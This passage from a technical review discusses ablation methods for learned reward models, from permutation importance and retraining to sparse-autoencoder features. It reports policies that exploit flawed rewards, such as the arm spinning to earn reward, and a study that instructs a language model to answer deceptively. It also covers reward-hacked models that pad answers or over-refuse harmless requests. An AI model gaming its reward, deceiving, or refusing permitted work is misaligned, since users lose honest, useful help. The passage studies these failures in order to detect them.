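Permuting uses real values but can combine them in unrealistic ways. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe a medical model with features for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. For rewards on transitions, shuffling a robot's position in the current state but not the next can create impossible jumps across a room, a problem that also affects EPIC.

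Hooker and Mentch measured the effect of such combinations by simulating an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and the first two had a correlation of 0 or 0.9. They fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear models to 2,000 observations, and repeated the simulation 50 times. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When the correlation was 0.9, it still ranked them correctly for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks it ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight 20% larger.

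The cause was extrapolation. If two features nearly always rise together, the training data contain almost no cases where one is high and the other low, but shuffling creates many. For these cases, each tree in a forest relies on training points from one end of the data or the other, so its prediction can change with a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks trained on similar data gave widely varying predictions for such cases.

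These predictions matter for a reward model because a policy trained to maximize its reward may reach unusual combinations of features. They would be irrelevant for a model that only ever sees data like its training data. A green tile away from the goal is new but possible, so its reward could change the agent's route, whereas the reward for a jump across the room doesn't matter because the agent can't make one. Researchers therefore need to check whether a new policy could reach the altered states, as well as whether those states resemble the demonstrations.

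### Replacing a feature without leaving the data

Conditional replacement draws the new value from those that are plausible given the other features. For example, it would always give men the value "not pregnant" for a pregnancy feature. To do this, the researcher has to model how the features depend on one another, which can be difficult with a high-dimensional state.

Borgonovo and colleagues describe a method that predicts the chosen feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors between records, and adds them back to the predictions. This keeps the new values closer to the data, but some still fall outside the possible range. They improve on this by converting each feature to a standard bell-shaped scale, shuffling the errors there, and converting the values back. The new records follow the same distribution as the originals if the features fit a Gaussian copula, a model that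 links variables through correlated bell curves. That assumption may fail for a robot whose position and joint angles obey exact geometric rules.

Conditional replacement gives correlated features less importance than ordinary permutation does, because it measures only the part of a feature's contribution that the other features cannot supply. Suppose a linear model has weights of 1 on two features, each with a variance of 1, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. When one feature is known, the remaining variance of the other is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The formulas that Hooker and Mentch prove for linear models with squared error then give each feature an importance of 2 under ordinary permutation but only 0.38 under conditional replacement.

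In the tile example, conditional replacement would leave every tile unchanged because the goal is always green. Both features would receive an importance of zero, although the model gives each a weight of 0.5.

### The case for retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. A network trained on intact images was 76.68% accurate on other intact images but only 0.5% accurate on the altered ones. Networks trained from scratch on altered images reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network failed mainly because the grey pixels were unfamiliar.

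Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), tests techniques that estimate the importance of each pixel:

1. Use the technique to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from different random starting points on the altered images.
4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other shares.

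Removing the top-ranked features should make accuracy fall quickly if the ranking is good. Many popular techniques did no better than a random ranking, and a researcher could easily have missed this without making that comparison.

Hooker and colleagues also checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which placed the uninformative features as the most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 uninformative features, or 75% of the total.

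### The retrained model is a different model

The main objection to retraining is that it examines a new model. In the tile example, the model retrained without colour has a weight of 1 on the goal, from which we cannot infer the original weight of 0.5. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it does not drop, either the original model did not use those inputs or other inputs carry the same information.

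*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) challenges the inference that a larger drop in accuracy after retraining means a better explanation of the original model. In its counterexample, the input is two independent random bits, and the correct label equals the first bit. One method removes whichever bit an explanation of the model identifies as important. If that is the second bit, the first remains, and a retrained model can predict perfectly. Another method always removes the first bit, regardless of the explanation. Retrained models can then only guess, so this method gets the better RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) score even though its choice contains no information about the original model.

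They found a similar effect in real images. Blurring an importance map cannot add information about the model that produced it, but Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area probably explains much of this. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. When the removed pixels are scattered, neighbouring pixels can provide similar information.

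A drop after retraining shows that the data contain no adequate substitute for the removed feature. Finding out whether the original reward used the feature requires a separate test of that reward.

Hooker and Mentch compared permutation with retraining on records of hourly bicycle rentals. Permutation ranked temperature as an important predictor, but temperature appeared quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then trained a new random forest, probably because other features carry much of the same information. They shuffled the column instead of deleting it so that both forests had the same number of inputs, which makes the comparison fairer.

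### Removing redundant features together

If two features can replace each other, the researcher has to remove both to see how much they matter. In the linear example with two features and a correlation of 0.9, retraining without one raises the mean squared error by 0.19. Retraining without both raises it by the variance of their sum, which is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. The joint effect is 20 times as large as either single effect. Hooker and Mentch point out that no single-feature score can recover the joint effect, and they describe removing both features and retraining as the most reliable check they know of.

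Testing every pair of features soon requires a lot of computation. The taxi model's 22 features form 231 pairs, and a redundant group may contain three or more features. Removing natural groups, such as every variable that describes an object's position, takes less computation, but the results apply to the group and do not show which member the original model used.

Grouping features by correlation alone can miss redundancy. For example, three features might each correlate weakly with a fourth but together determine it exactly. Training a small model to predict the removed feature from the remaining ones would reveal this. If the prediction is accurate, retraining without the feature will probably reduce performance only slightly, even if the original reward relied on it heavily.

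### Causal confusion in reward learning

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the real cause in the training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in rewards learned from pairwise comparisons. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward for each task, so they could check what the learned reward got wrong.

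The trajectories came from an expert policy whose share of random actions ranged from 0% to 100%. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 pairs to compare. A reward network with two hidden layers trained on these comparisons, and a relearning test then ran for a million steps. In Reacher, a two-joint arm had to touch a target. In the other tasks, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on the person's arm. The results are averages over three random seeds.

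| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failed policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the successful policies did, so poor policy training cannot explain the failures. In Reacher, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the policy trained on it and 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

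The failed Reacher policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, high speed correlated slightly with high reward, and the network gave speed a small positive effect. Spinning took the speed far beyond its usual range, so this small effect produced a large reward. A masking test on the training trajectories would probably have ranked speed as a minor feature, because speed varied much less there.

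Tien and colleagues then ran a retraining ablation. The true Reacher reward depends only on distance to the target and movement effort. Eight of the network's other inputs, including joint angles and speeds, were distractors with no direct effect on the true reward. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Accuracy on new comparisons improved only slightly, so accuracy alone would have given almost no reason to remove the distractors.

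Removing distractors did not help with the feeding task, because the main error involved a feature that belonged in the reward. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The network learned to use the signed difference in position instead, because the spoon nearly always approached from the front in the training data. It therefore gave higher rewards when the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. Masking this feature would show that the network used it but would not reveal the error, because the true reward uses it too. To detect the error, a researcher would have to check the reward the network gives when the spoon is behind the head.

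Another feeding test showed how a missing feature can distort the weights on the rest, as in the cup-carrying example. When the researchers hid the information about food from the reward network, the policy's success rate fell to 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the network could observe everything relevant. The new reward put more weight on a joint angle and two components of the action, none of which mattered to the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed that information.

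The robot still failed at itch scratching after the researchers removed the distractors, supplied more data and used larger networks. Performance improved drastically when they added a feature that recorded whether the robot had completed a scratch. The original inputs contained enough information to work this out, but the networks had not learned to combine them. A low score after retraining can therefore mean that the remaining features contain the needed information but are too hard to combine.

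As with the Mirage reward, EPIC distances depended on which states the researchers sampled. On the training states, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one, with EPIC distances of 0.210 and 0.233. But on the states the new policies visited, the larger network was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. An ablation scored only on the training states could therefore favour the worse reward.

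### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

Trying every possible removal is slow, so researchers often begin with a saliency map, which estimates how sensitive the output is to each input. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses two kinds. A gradient map shows how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly, so it suits inputs that matter individually. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when each region of an image is blurred in turn, so it suits objects that cover many pixels.

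They trained networks to predict the true reward from an expert policy's transitions. This is easier than IRL because the network receives the correct reward for every training example. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner of a small grid. The reward was 1 when the agent moved onto the goal and 0 otherwise.

The network received images of the current state and the next state. Computing the true reward requires both, because the agent hides the goal block when it stands on it. The program that generated the reward found the goal in the current state and checked whether the agent covered it in the next. But the gradient map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the next state. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, outputting 0 if a goal block was visible in the next state and 1 otherwise.

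They tested the guess with counterfactual inputs, which are transitions altered by hand to separate two explanations. When they deleted the goal block from the images, the network's output was nearly 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When the agent reached one goal block while a second was still visible, the output was nearly 0. With many extra goal blocks, it was strongly negative. All three results contradicted the true rule. Each visible block also lowered the reward, which the original guess had not predicted.

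Policies trained on this reward nevertheless did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, even in a new grid with two goals. The reward's outputs had shifted, but reaching a goal still earned more than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the reward would fail badly in an environment containing an object that removes all the goal blocks. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object, even though doing so earns nothing under the true reward.

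Occlusion maps revealed another shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game. The network depended most on the score display, because the displayed score changed at the same time as the reward. In Breakout, where the display updated one step later, the network depended on the ball. The researchers then removed the score display and trained new policies on the same learned rewards. The Seaquest reward became much noisier, and the policy's return fell from 712 to 540. But the return of policies trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the learned reward's policy rose from 41% to 58% of the return achieved with the true reward. These figures combine the effect of removing the display on the reward with its effect on the policy, which sees the same altered screen.

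Gradient maps can miss features that strongly affect a reward. Hooker and Mentch note that a function with a sharp threshold can have a low gradient at every observed point if none lies near the threshold. A reward with a large penalty for going over a cliff could therefore seem not to depend on position when its gradients are computed only on safe demonstrations.

Testing a reward with hand-made inputs requires someone to suspect a particular error in advance. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, automated the search for inputs to test rewards learned by adversarial IRL. The method pairs part of a trajectory with an alternative and shows the reward for each. For example, a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving would suggest that the reward function discourages swerving. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*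 (2024) adds that using trajectories guarantees feasible alternatives, while editing images by hand does not.

Wehner tested how informative the pairs were by training another model to predict rewards from them. This model, a stand-in for a human reader, learned a substantial amount that generalized to other trajectories, but it did not capture every aspect of the reward. The result does not show whether people would learn as much.

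### Checking an ablation against a known process

Even a careful ablation of a fitted model may give the wrong answer about the people whose behaviour the model was fitted to. Xie (2026) tested this in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* using simulated participants whose decision rule was known exactly. The fitted models predicted choices directly rather than inferring a reward function, but IRL researchers draw the same kind of conclusion when they treat an ablation as evidence about a demonstrator.

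In the main task, each participant made 200 choices among four options whose average payoffs drifted over time. A weight set how much past payoffs influenced each choice, relative to a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, and at a weight of 1 only payoffs mattered. Participants kept a running estimate of each option's value and chose the best one 92.5% of the time, with the rest spread evenly over the other options.

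Xie trained three kinds of neural network on the choices and payoffs, and separate versions of each on the choices alone. The networks were a recurrent network called a GRU, a Transformer and a fine-tuned LLaMA language model. At a weight of 1, LLaMA's average loss was 0.392 with payoffs and 0.475 without them, compared with 1.386 for random guessing. The choices alone were informative because they partly reflected earlier payoffs. A participant who keeps choosing one option has probably been getting good payoffs from it. The small increase in loss after retraining without payoffs could therefore make payoffs seem to have little influence, when in fact they drove every systematic choice.

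The masking test used donor replacement, in which each participant kept their own choices but received another participant's complete sequence of payoffs, in its original order. The fitted models then predicted each next choice from the mixed history. Xie gave the same mixed histories to the true decision rule, which showed how large the effect should be. The table gives the results at a weight of 1, averaged over 20 ways of assigning donors.

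| Predictor | Loss with original payoffs | Increase after donor replacement | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True decision rule | 0.356 | 2.067 | 0 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 | 0.592 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.194 | 0.539 |

The response error compares how each option's probability changed in the model with how it changed under the true rule, so lower is better. All three networks predicted well but reacted far too little to the altered payoffs. With donor payoffs, the true rule's typical probability for the actual choice fell by a factor of about 8, while the Transformer's fell by a factor of less than 1.1.

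A simple learning model with two fitted parameters predicted worse than any of the networks, with a loss of 0.556, but had a lower response error of 0.407. This may be because it updates its values in much the same way as the true rule. In a second task, where participants explored a grid of payoffs, LLaMA beat the simple model on both measures. So neither predictive accuracy nor simplicity reliably showed which model would respond correctly.

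The replacement value also mattered. In a related analysis, donor payoffs raised the true rule's loss by 2.060, but a constant payoff of 50 raised it by only 1.043. The Transformer's loss rose by 0.094 with donor payoffs and by 0.220 when Xie deleted the payoffs from its input. Deleting them raised its loss by 0.257 even when the weight was 0 and payoffs had no influence on the participants. The unfamiliar input format probably caused that increase.

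Donor replacement also creates inconsistent histories, because it changes the payoffs but keeps the choices the participant made after receiving the original ones. The true rule is tested on the same histories, so the comparison is fair. However, its response does not measure what would happen if someone changed the payoffs during the task, since a real person would then have chosen differently.

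An IRL researcher can run a similar check by generating demonstrations from a known reward, fitting the usual model to them, and applying the same ablation to both the known and learned rewards. If the two rewards respond differently, the ablation is unreliable for that pipeline and should not be used to support claims about real demonstrators. Agreement is encouraging, but its relevance still depends on how closely the simulated demonstrations resemble the real ones.

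## Removing directions inside a learned reward model

Input features have names, such as road type or cup height, but a learned embedding is a list of unnamed numbers. To find out how a reward uses the embedding, a researcher could set each number to zero in turn. If zeroing coordinate 17 lowers the reward, the reward depends on that coordinate, but the coordinate usually does not represent a single concept, because training seldom favors storing one concept per coordinate.

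### Why coordinate 17 has no fixed meaning

Suppose an embedding holds two numbers, a robot's position p and the height q of its cup. They are independent, each has a variance of 1, and the reward is p − 3q. Rotating the embedding by 45 degrees replaces them with

u = (p + q) / √2 and v = (q − p) / √2

In the new coordinates, the reward is −√2u − 2√2v, which equals p − 3q in every state. The two models therefore give the same rewards and train the same policies, but ablating their coordinates gives different results. The table shows a state where p and q both equal 1.

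| Embedding | Original reward | First coordinate set to zero | Second coordinate set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| u and v | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Over all states, p accounts for 10% of the reward's variance and q for 90%, while u accounts for 20% and v for 80%. Another rotation would put the whole reward on one coordinate. In a longer embedding of this kind, the right rotation can give coordinate 17 any share of the reward, from none to all.

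The same holds for any linear reward w · z on an embedding z, because (Rw) · (Rz) = w · z for any rotation R. A neural network that begins with a weighted sum can also compensate for a rotation of its input by rotating those weights. A penalty on squared weights doesn't favour any rotation, because rotating a weight vector keeps its length. A penalty on absolute weights does favour some rotations, as do activation functions that act on each coordinate separately, so these can give single coordinates some meaning. But a network often represents more concepts than it has coordinates, so each coordinate still contributes to many of them.

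A researcher can avoid the problem by removing a direction instead of a coordinate. For a direction d of length 1, the altered embedding is

z′ = z − (d · z)d

In the example, the direction for height is (0, 1) in the original embedding and (1/√2, 1/√2) in the rotated one. Removing that direction changes the reward from −2 to 1 in both embeddings. The result no longer depends on the choice of coordinates, but the researcher has to find the direction for height first.

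### What a probe can and cannot find

If a linear probe predicts height from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, its weights give a candidate direction for height. But the probe shows only that the embedding contains information about height, not that the reward depends on it.

In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) trained two embeddings to keep different information and used probes to check them. Their IRL method infers rewards for combinations of goal and dynamics that never appear together in the demonstrations. For example, the demonstrations might include a robot with a weakened joint and a robot running at a target speed, but not a robot with a weakened joint running at that speed.

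One network produces a dynamics embedding and another produces a goal embedding. Training pulls two dynamics embeddings together if the states share the same dynamics and the same stage of the task, even when their goals differ. It pushes them apart if the dynamics or the stage differs. The goal network trains in the same way with the two factors swapped. The reward for a state is

(dynamics embedding · average expert dynamics embedding) + (goal embedding · average expert goal embedding)

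with both averages taken over expert states at the same stage. Training and reward depend on the embeddings only through dot products like these, so rotating either embedding changes nothing.

After training, Gui and colleagues fitted small two-layer probes to each frozen embedding.

| Embedding | Accuracy in predicting dynamics (chance 20%) | Accuracy in predicting the goal (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
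| Dynamics | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| Goal | 34.5% | 97.1% |

The two high scores are unsurprising because each network receives its own factor's label as an input. The 43.6% score is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect prediction, even though that embedding was meant to leave the goal out. Gui and colleagues attribute the leftover information mainly to a margin in the training loss, which stops pushing two embeddings apart once they are different enough. This explanation seems incomplete because the margin for the dynamics embedding applies to pairs with different dynamics or stages, whereas removing the goal requires pairs with the same dynamics and different goals to have identical embeddings.

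The probe score doesn't show whether the reward uses the goal information. Suppose that, for one setting of the dynamics, expert states have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) under one goal and (0.8, −0.6) under another. A probe can predict the goal perfectly from the second number. If the demonstrations include both goals equally often, the average expert embedding is (0.8, 0), and the dynamics part of the reward is 0.64 for either goal, so the goal information has no effect on it. If the demonstrations include only the first goal, the average is (0.8, 0.6), and the same term is 1 for the first goal and 0.28 for the second.

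The second case matters for ConTraIRL because its target tasks combine a familiar dynamics setting with a goal that never appeared with it. The method partly corrects for such mismatches using a few expert states from the target task, normally 20% of one trajectory. Without these states, the average return on the HalfCheetah robot fell from 95% of the expert's to 4%. Leftover goal information in the dynamics embedding could be one of many reasons. To test this, a researcher would need to remove that information, recompute the reward and train a new policy. Removing a single direction might not be enough, since the probes were nonlinear.

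In an ablation, Gui and colleagues retrained the model with one network encoding both factors. Average return fell from 95% to 59% of the expert's on HalfCheetah, and from 93% to 27% on Ant, a four-legged robot. Separate embeddings clearly helped, but this result is compatible with either account of the leftover information.

### Ablation with a sparse autoencoder

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once and needs no labels. It takes an activation h, the vector of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next, and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called a dictionary:

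h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and each f is the strength of one feature. An encoder calculates the strengths from h, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Training minimises the squared difference between h and the sum. Some versions penalise large strengths, while the TopK version keeps only the k largest. A person or a language model then labels a feature based on the inputs that activate it most.

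To remove a set of features, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Encode the activation to get the feature strengths.
2. Set the strengths of the chosen features to zero.
3. Decode the remaining features into a new activation.
4. Add back the reconstruction error, the part of the original activation that the dictionary failed to reproduce.
5. Run the rest of the model on the result and measure the change in its output.

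With a linear decoder, the new activation is simply h minus f × d for each removed feature.

Suppose a linear reward receives 1 from one feature, −1 from another and 0.3 from the reconstruction error, for a total of 0.3. Removing the second feature raises the reward to 1.3, a change of 1. A researcher who forgot to add the error back would get a reward of 1 and report a change of only 0.7.

In real models, the reconstruction error can be much larger than the effect under study. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features whose reconstructions had a squared error of 0.21 relative to the original activations, which implies an error vector nearly half as long as the activation. The 16 features in one of the paper's main tests accounted for only 5.7% of the activation's length. Without the fourth step, most of the change in the activation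 would have come from reconstruction error rather than from removing those features.

Zero is a more natural replacement value here than for many inputs because most features are usually off, though it is less so for a feature that is nearly always on.

### Features that a probe finds and features that a model uses

Tiwari and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They gave it factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They also applied an existing linear probe for truth to the model's activations, and it scored a true statement above a false one in 98% of pairs. The experiment involved no reward model, but the same method would work with a reward in place of the answer.

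They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature's strength. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common, far more than the two or three expected by chance. Still, most of the features that aligned best with the probe were not among those that the model's preference was most sensitive to.

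They then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured how much the probe's output changed, as a fraction of its usual size.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's output, using alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
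| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the best-aligned features moved the probe's output three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped, because the best-aligned features accounted for 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings.

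The probe did find something relevant, since removing its whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. But alignment alone doesn't show which features are important, because it ignores how strongly each feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. The set in the top row takes strength into account, and it shares only 3 of its 16 features with the best-aligned set.

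The direction of the flips also matters. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features influenced the answers, but removing them did not make the model honest. Similarly, if removing a feature labelled "flattery" lowers a reward, the remaining reward may not score unflattering answers accurately.

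Removing more features can also hide an effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed shared features in order of importance, 31% of answers had flipped after 96 removals, but only 10% after all 126. Removing the last 30 had the opposite effect and partly cancelled the earlier change.

All these results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary. The random sets matched the others only in number, so they are a weak control.

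### Why random controls must be active

Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, 192 of which are active for each input. If a researcher removes 16 random features as a control, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them is active for a given input. In the other 95% of cases, all 16 are already zero, so removing them changes nothing. Removing almost any set of active features will therefore have a larger effect than the control, even if those features are unrelated to the concept under study.

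A fair control removes the same number of features, chosen to be active about as often and about as strongly as the target features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used such controls on Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Their tasks required the model to follow a pattern or rule given in the prompt. In the word-label task, for example, the prompt shows which label goes with each pair of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label when a pair appears among distractors.

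They selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and spread across nearly all the prompt templates. They then removed these features together at the last position of the prompt and restored the reconstruction error. They tested only on examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For comparison, they also removed 20 matched random sets of features. The table shows some of the results for three types of dictionary, each with about 65,000 features.

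| Task and dictionary type | Features removed | Accuracy without the selected features | Average accuracy without matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word labels, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Word labels, Matryoshka | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |
| Word labels, ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Copying a sequence, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

Removing the nine features selected from the TopK dictionary had a large effect that removing the matched controls did not reproduce. In the copying task, removing the selected features reduced accuracy by 4.3 points, but removing the controls also reduced it by 1.7 points. Using inactive features as the control would have left accuracy at 100%, making the whole 4.3-point drop appear to come from the selected features.

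Matching also helps with the problem of replacement values. The selected features were active in at least nine examples out of ten, so setting them to zero puts the model in an unusual state. The control features were active about as often, so setting them to zero should put the model in a similarly unusual state. The results apply to each set as a whole and, as Hoang and colleagues note, do not imply that every feature in a set is necessary.

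Hoang and colleagues then removed single features and compared how the model's output scores changed in different contexts. Few features had the same kind of effect in every context. Removing a feature always changes the activation along one direction, but later layers can turn that change into different outputs depending on the rest of the prompt.

The effect of removing a feature from a reward model therefore depends on the layer. If the dictionary describes the last activation before a linear reward, removing a feature with strength f and reward weight ω always changes the reward by −ωf. If it describes a middle layer, removing the feature could raise the reward of one response by 1 and lower that of another by 1. The average change would be zero, although the feature affects both responses. Reporting the spread and sign of the changes along with the average would reveal these effects.

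### Sparse features in language reward models

Research on sparse features in language-model rewards began with models already in use. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used the term "learned feedback patterns" for activation patterns that a model learns during reinforcement learning from human feedback and that improve its performance on that task. They trained probes on sparse features to predict the feedback a response would receive, and compared the predictions with the true feedback. They also checked whether the features that the probes linked to positive feedback matched those that GPT-4 had described as relevant. Such agreement shows that feedback can be read from the features, but testing whether the model uses them still requires removing them.

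In an early study posted on LessWrong in 2024, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann applied sparse autoencoders directly to a preference model and looked for features that affected its reward.

SARM, a more recent design, makes the sparse features part of the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first trained a dictionary on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model. They discarded the later layers and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the feature strengths:

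reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The encoder stayed fixed while the weights and the earlier layers were trained on about 80,000 pairwise comparisons. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the activation has numbers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, this gives 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.

This design makes ablation easy, because setting w to zero removes exactly that feature's contribution. Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, and the distribution of other rewards hardly changed. Changing a feature's weight can only change the rewards of responses where that feature is active, so the test mainly shows that the feature is active in the right places. It doesn't show whether a policy trained on the altered reward would be safer.

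The labels also need checking. GPT-4o read texts that activate one positively weighted feature and labelled the feature "ethical considerations". Zhang and colleagues show three of these texts. Two fit the label, but the third is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions, so the feature might partly reward polite endings. Scoring the same answer with and without such an ending would test this.

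Zhang and colleagues compared SARM with two variants on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how well reward models rank responses.

| Encoder | Overall score | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear layer of the same size | 68.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder trained on the last token of each sentence | 73.6 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |

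The encoders at the top and bottom of the table have the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone does not explain the 5.2-point difference. This comparison is therefore more informative than one between SARM and an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward benefits from the sparse autoencoder's structured, interpretable features.

The scores support the narrower conclusion that pretraining the encoder helped in this experiment. Pretraining on 50 million text sequences could have helped by preserving useful information, whether or not people can interpret the features. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the random encoder stayed fixed or trained with the rest of the model. They also do not report how much the scores varied between seeds, which makes the reliability of the difference hard to judge. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from the "focus"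 and "ties" categories, and the random encoder did slightly better on mathematics.

The random encoder scored 68.4, which also beat two established reward models with 7.5 billion parameters, at 66.5 and 67.7. The layers below the encoder can probably adapt to random features well enough to rank responses. A good benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a reward model's features match human concepts.

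Those trainable layers create another difficulty for SARM itself. The dictionary was trained to describe the original model's activations, but training on preferences changes the activations that reach it, so a feature may no longer respond to the same concept. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by labelling the features after reward training, using texts that then activate them.

### Decomposing an inferred reward

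SARM is trained on comparisons. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead start from behaviour, as IRL does. When the original reward model is unavailable, they try to infer the objectives a language model learned during reinforcement learning.

For each prompt, they sample one response from the trained model and four from the model before training. A new reward network has to pick out the trained model's response, and assigns each response i the probability

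exp R(i) / (sum of exp R over all five responses)

If the trained model's response has a reward of 2 and the other four have 0, the probability is about 0.65. With enough data, the reward approaches the log of the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the introduction of *IR³* gives 0.89 as the minimum. The relearning test described earlier is further evidence that the reconstructed rewards train similar policies.

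They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the last activation before the linear reward. An extra term in its loss penalised reconstruction errors that would change the reward, so that the dictionary would keep small parts of the activation that have a large effect on the reward. The reward is then a sum of separate contributions ωf, as in SARM.

The method needs a few hundred examples of known reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task well) to find the features behind it. It compares each feature's average contribution on these examples with its usual contribution, and flags features whose average is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if a feature normally contributes 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but averages 0.7 on the hacked examples, it is three standard deviations above normal and is flagged.

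The method flagged 22 features for a model that had learned to write overlong answers. Beigi and colleagues grouped them into verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The method also flagged 19 features for an overcautious model, related to refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

They next removed the flagged features from the reward and continued training the overcautious model on what was left. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 10.8%, while refusals of harmful ones stayed at about 90%. This is stronger evidence than a change in the reward alone because it shows how the ablated reward affects a policy. The main results compare this approach with other training methods, such as length penalties. A matched control would remove 19 other features with similar activity and contributions to the reward, then continue training in the same way, to show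 how much of the improvement depended on the flagged features.

The decomposition also describes the reconstructed reward, which may differ from the one used to train the model. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to detailed answers, and the language model becomes both more detailed and more verbose. Verbosity helps distinguish its responses from the earlier model's, so the reconstructed reward may include a verbosity feature even if the original reward did not depend on length. Removing that feature could still improve the model, but that would not mean the original reward favored verbosity.

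### Another dictionary, other features

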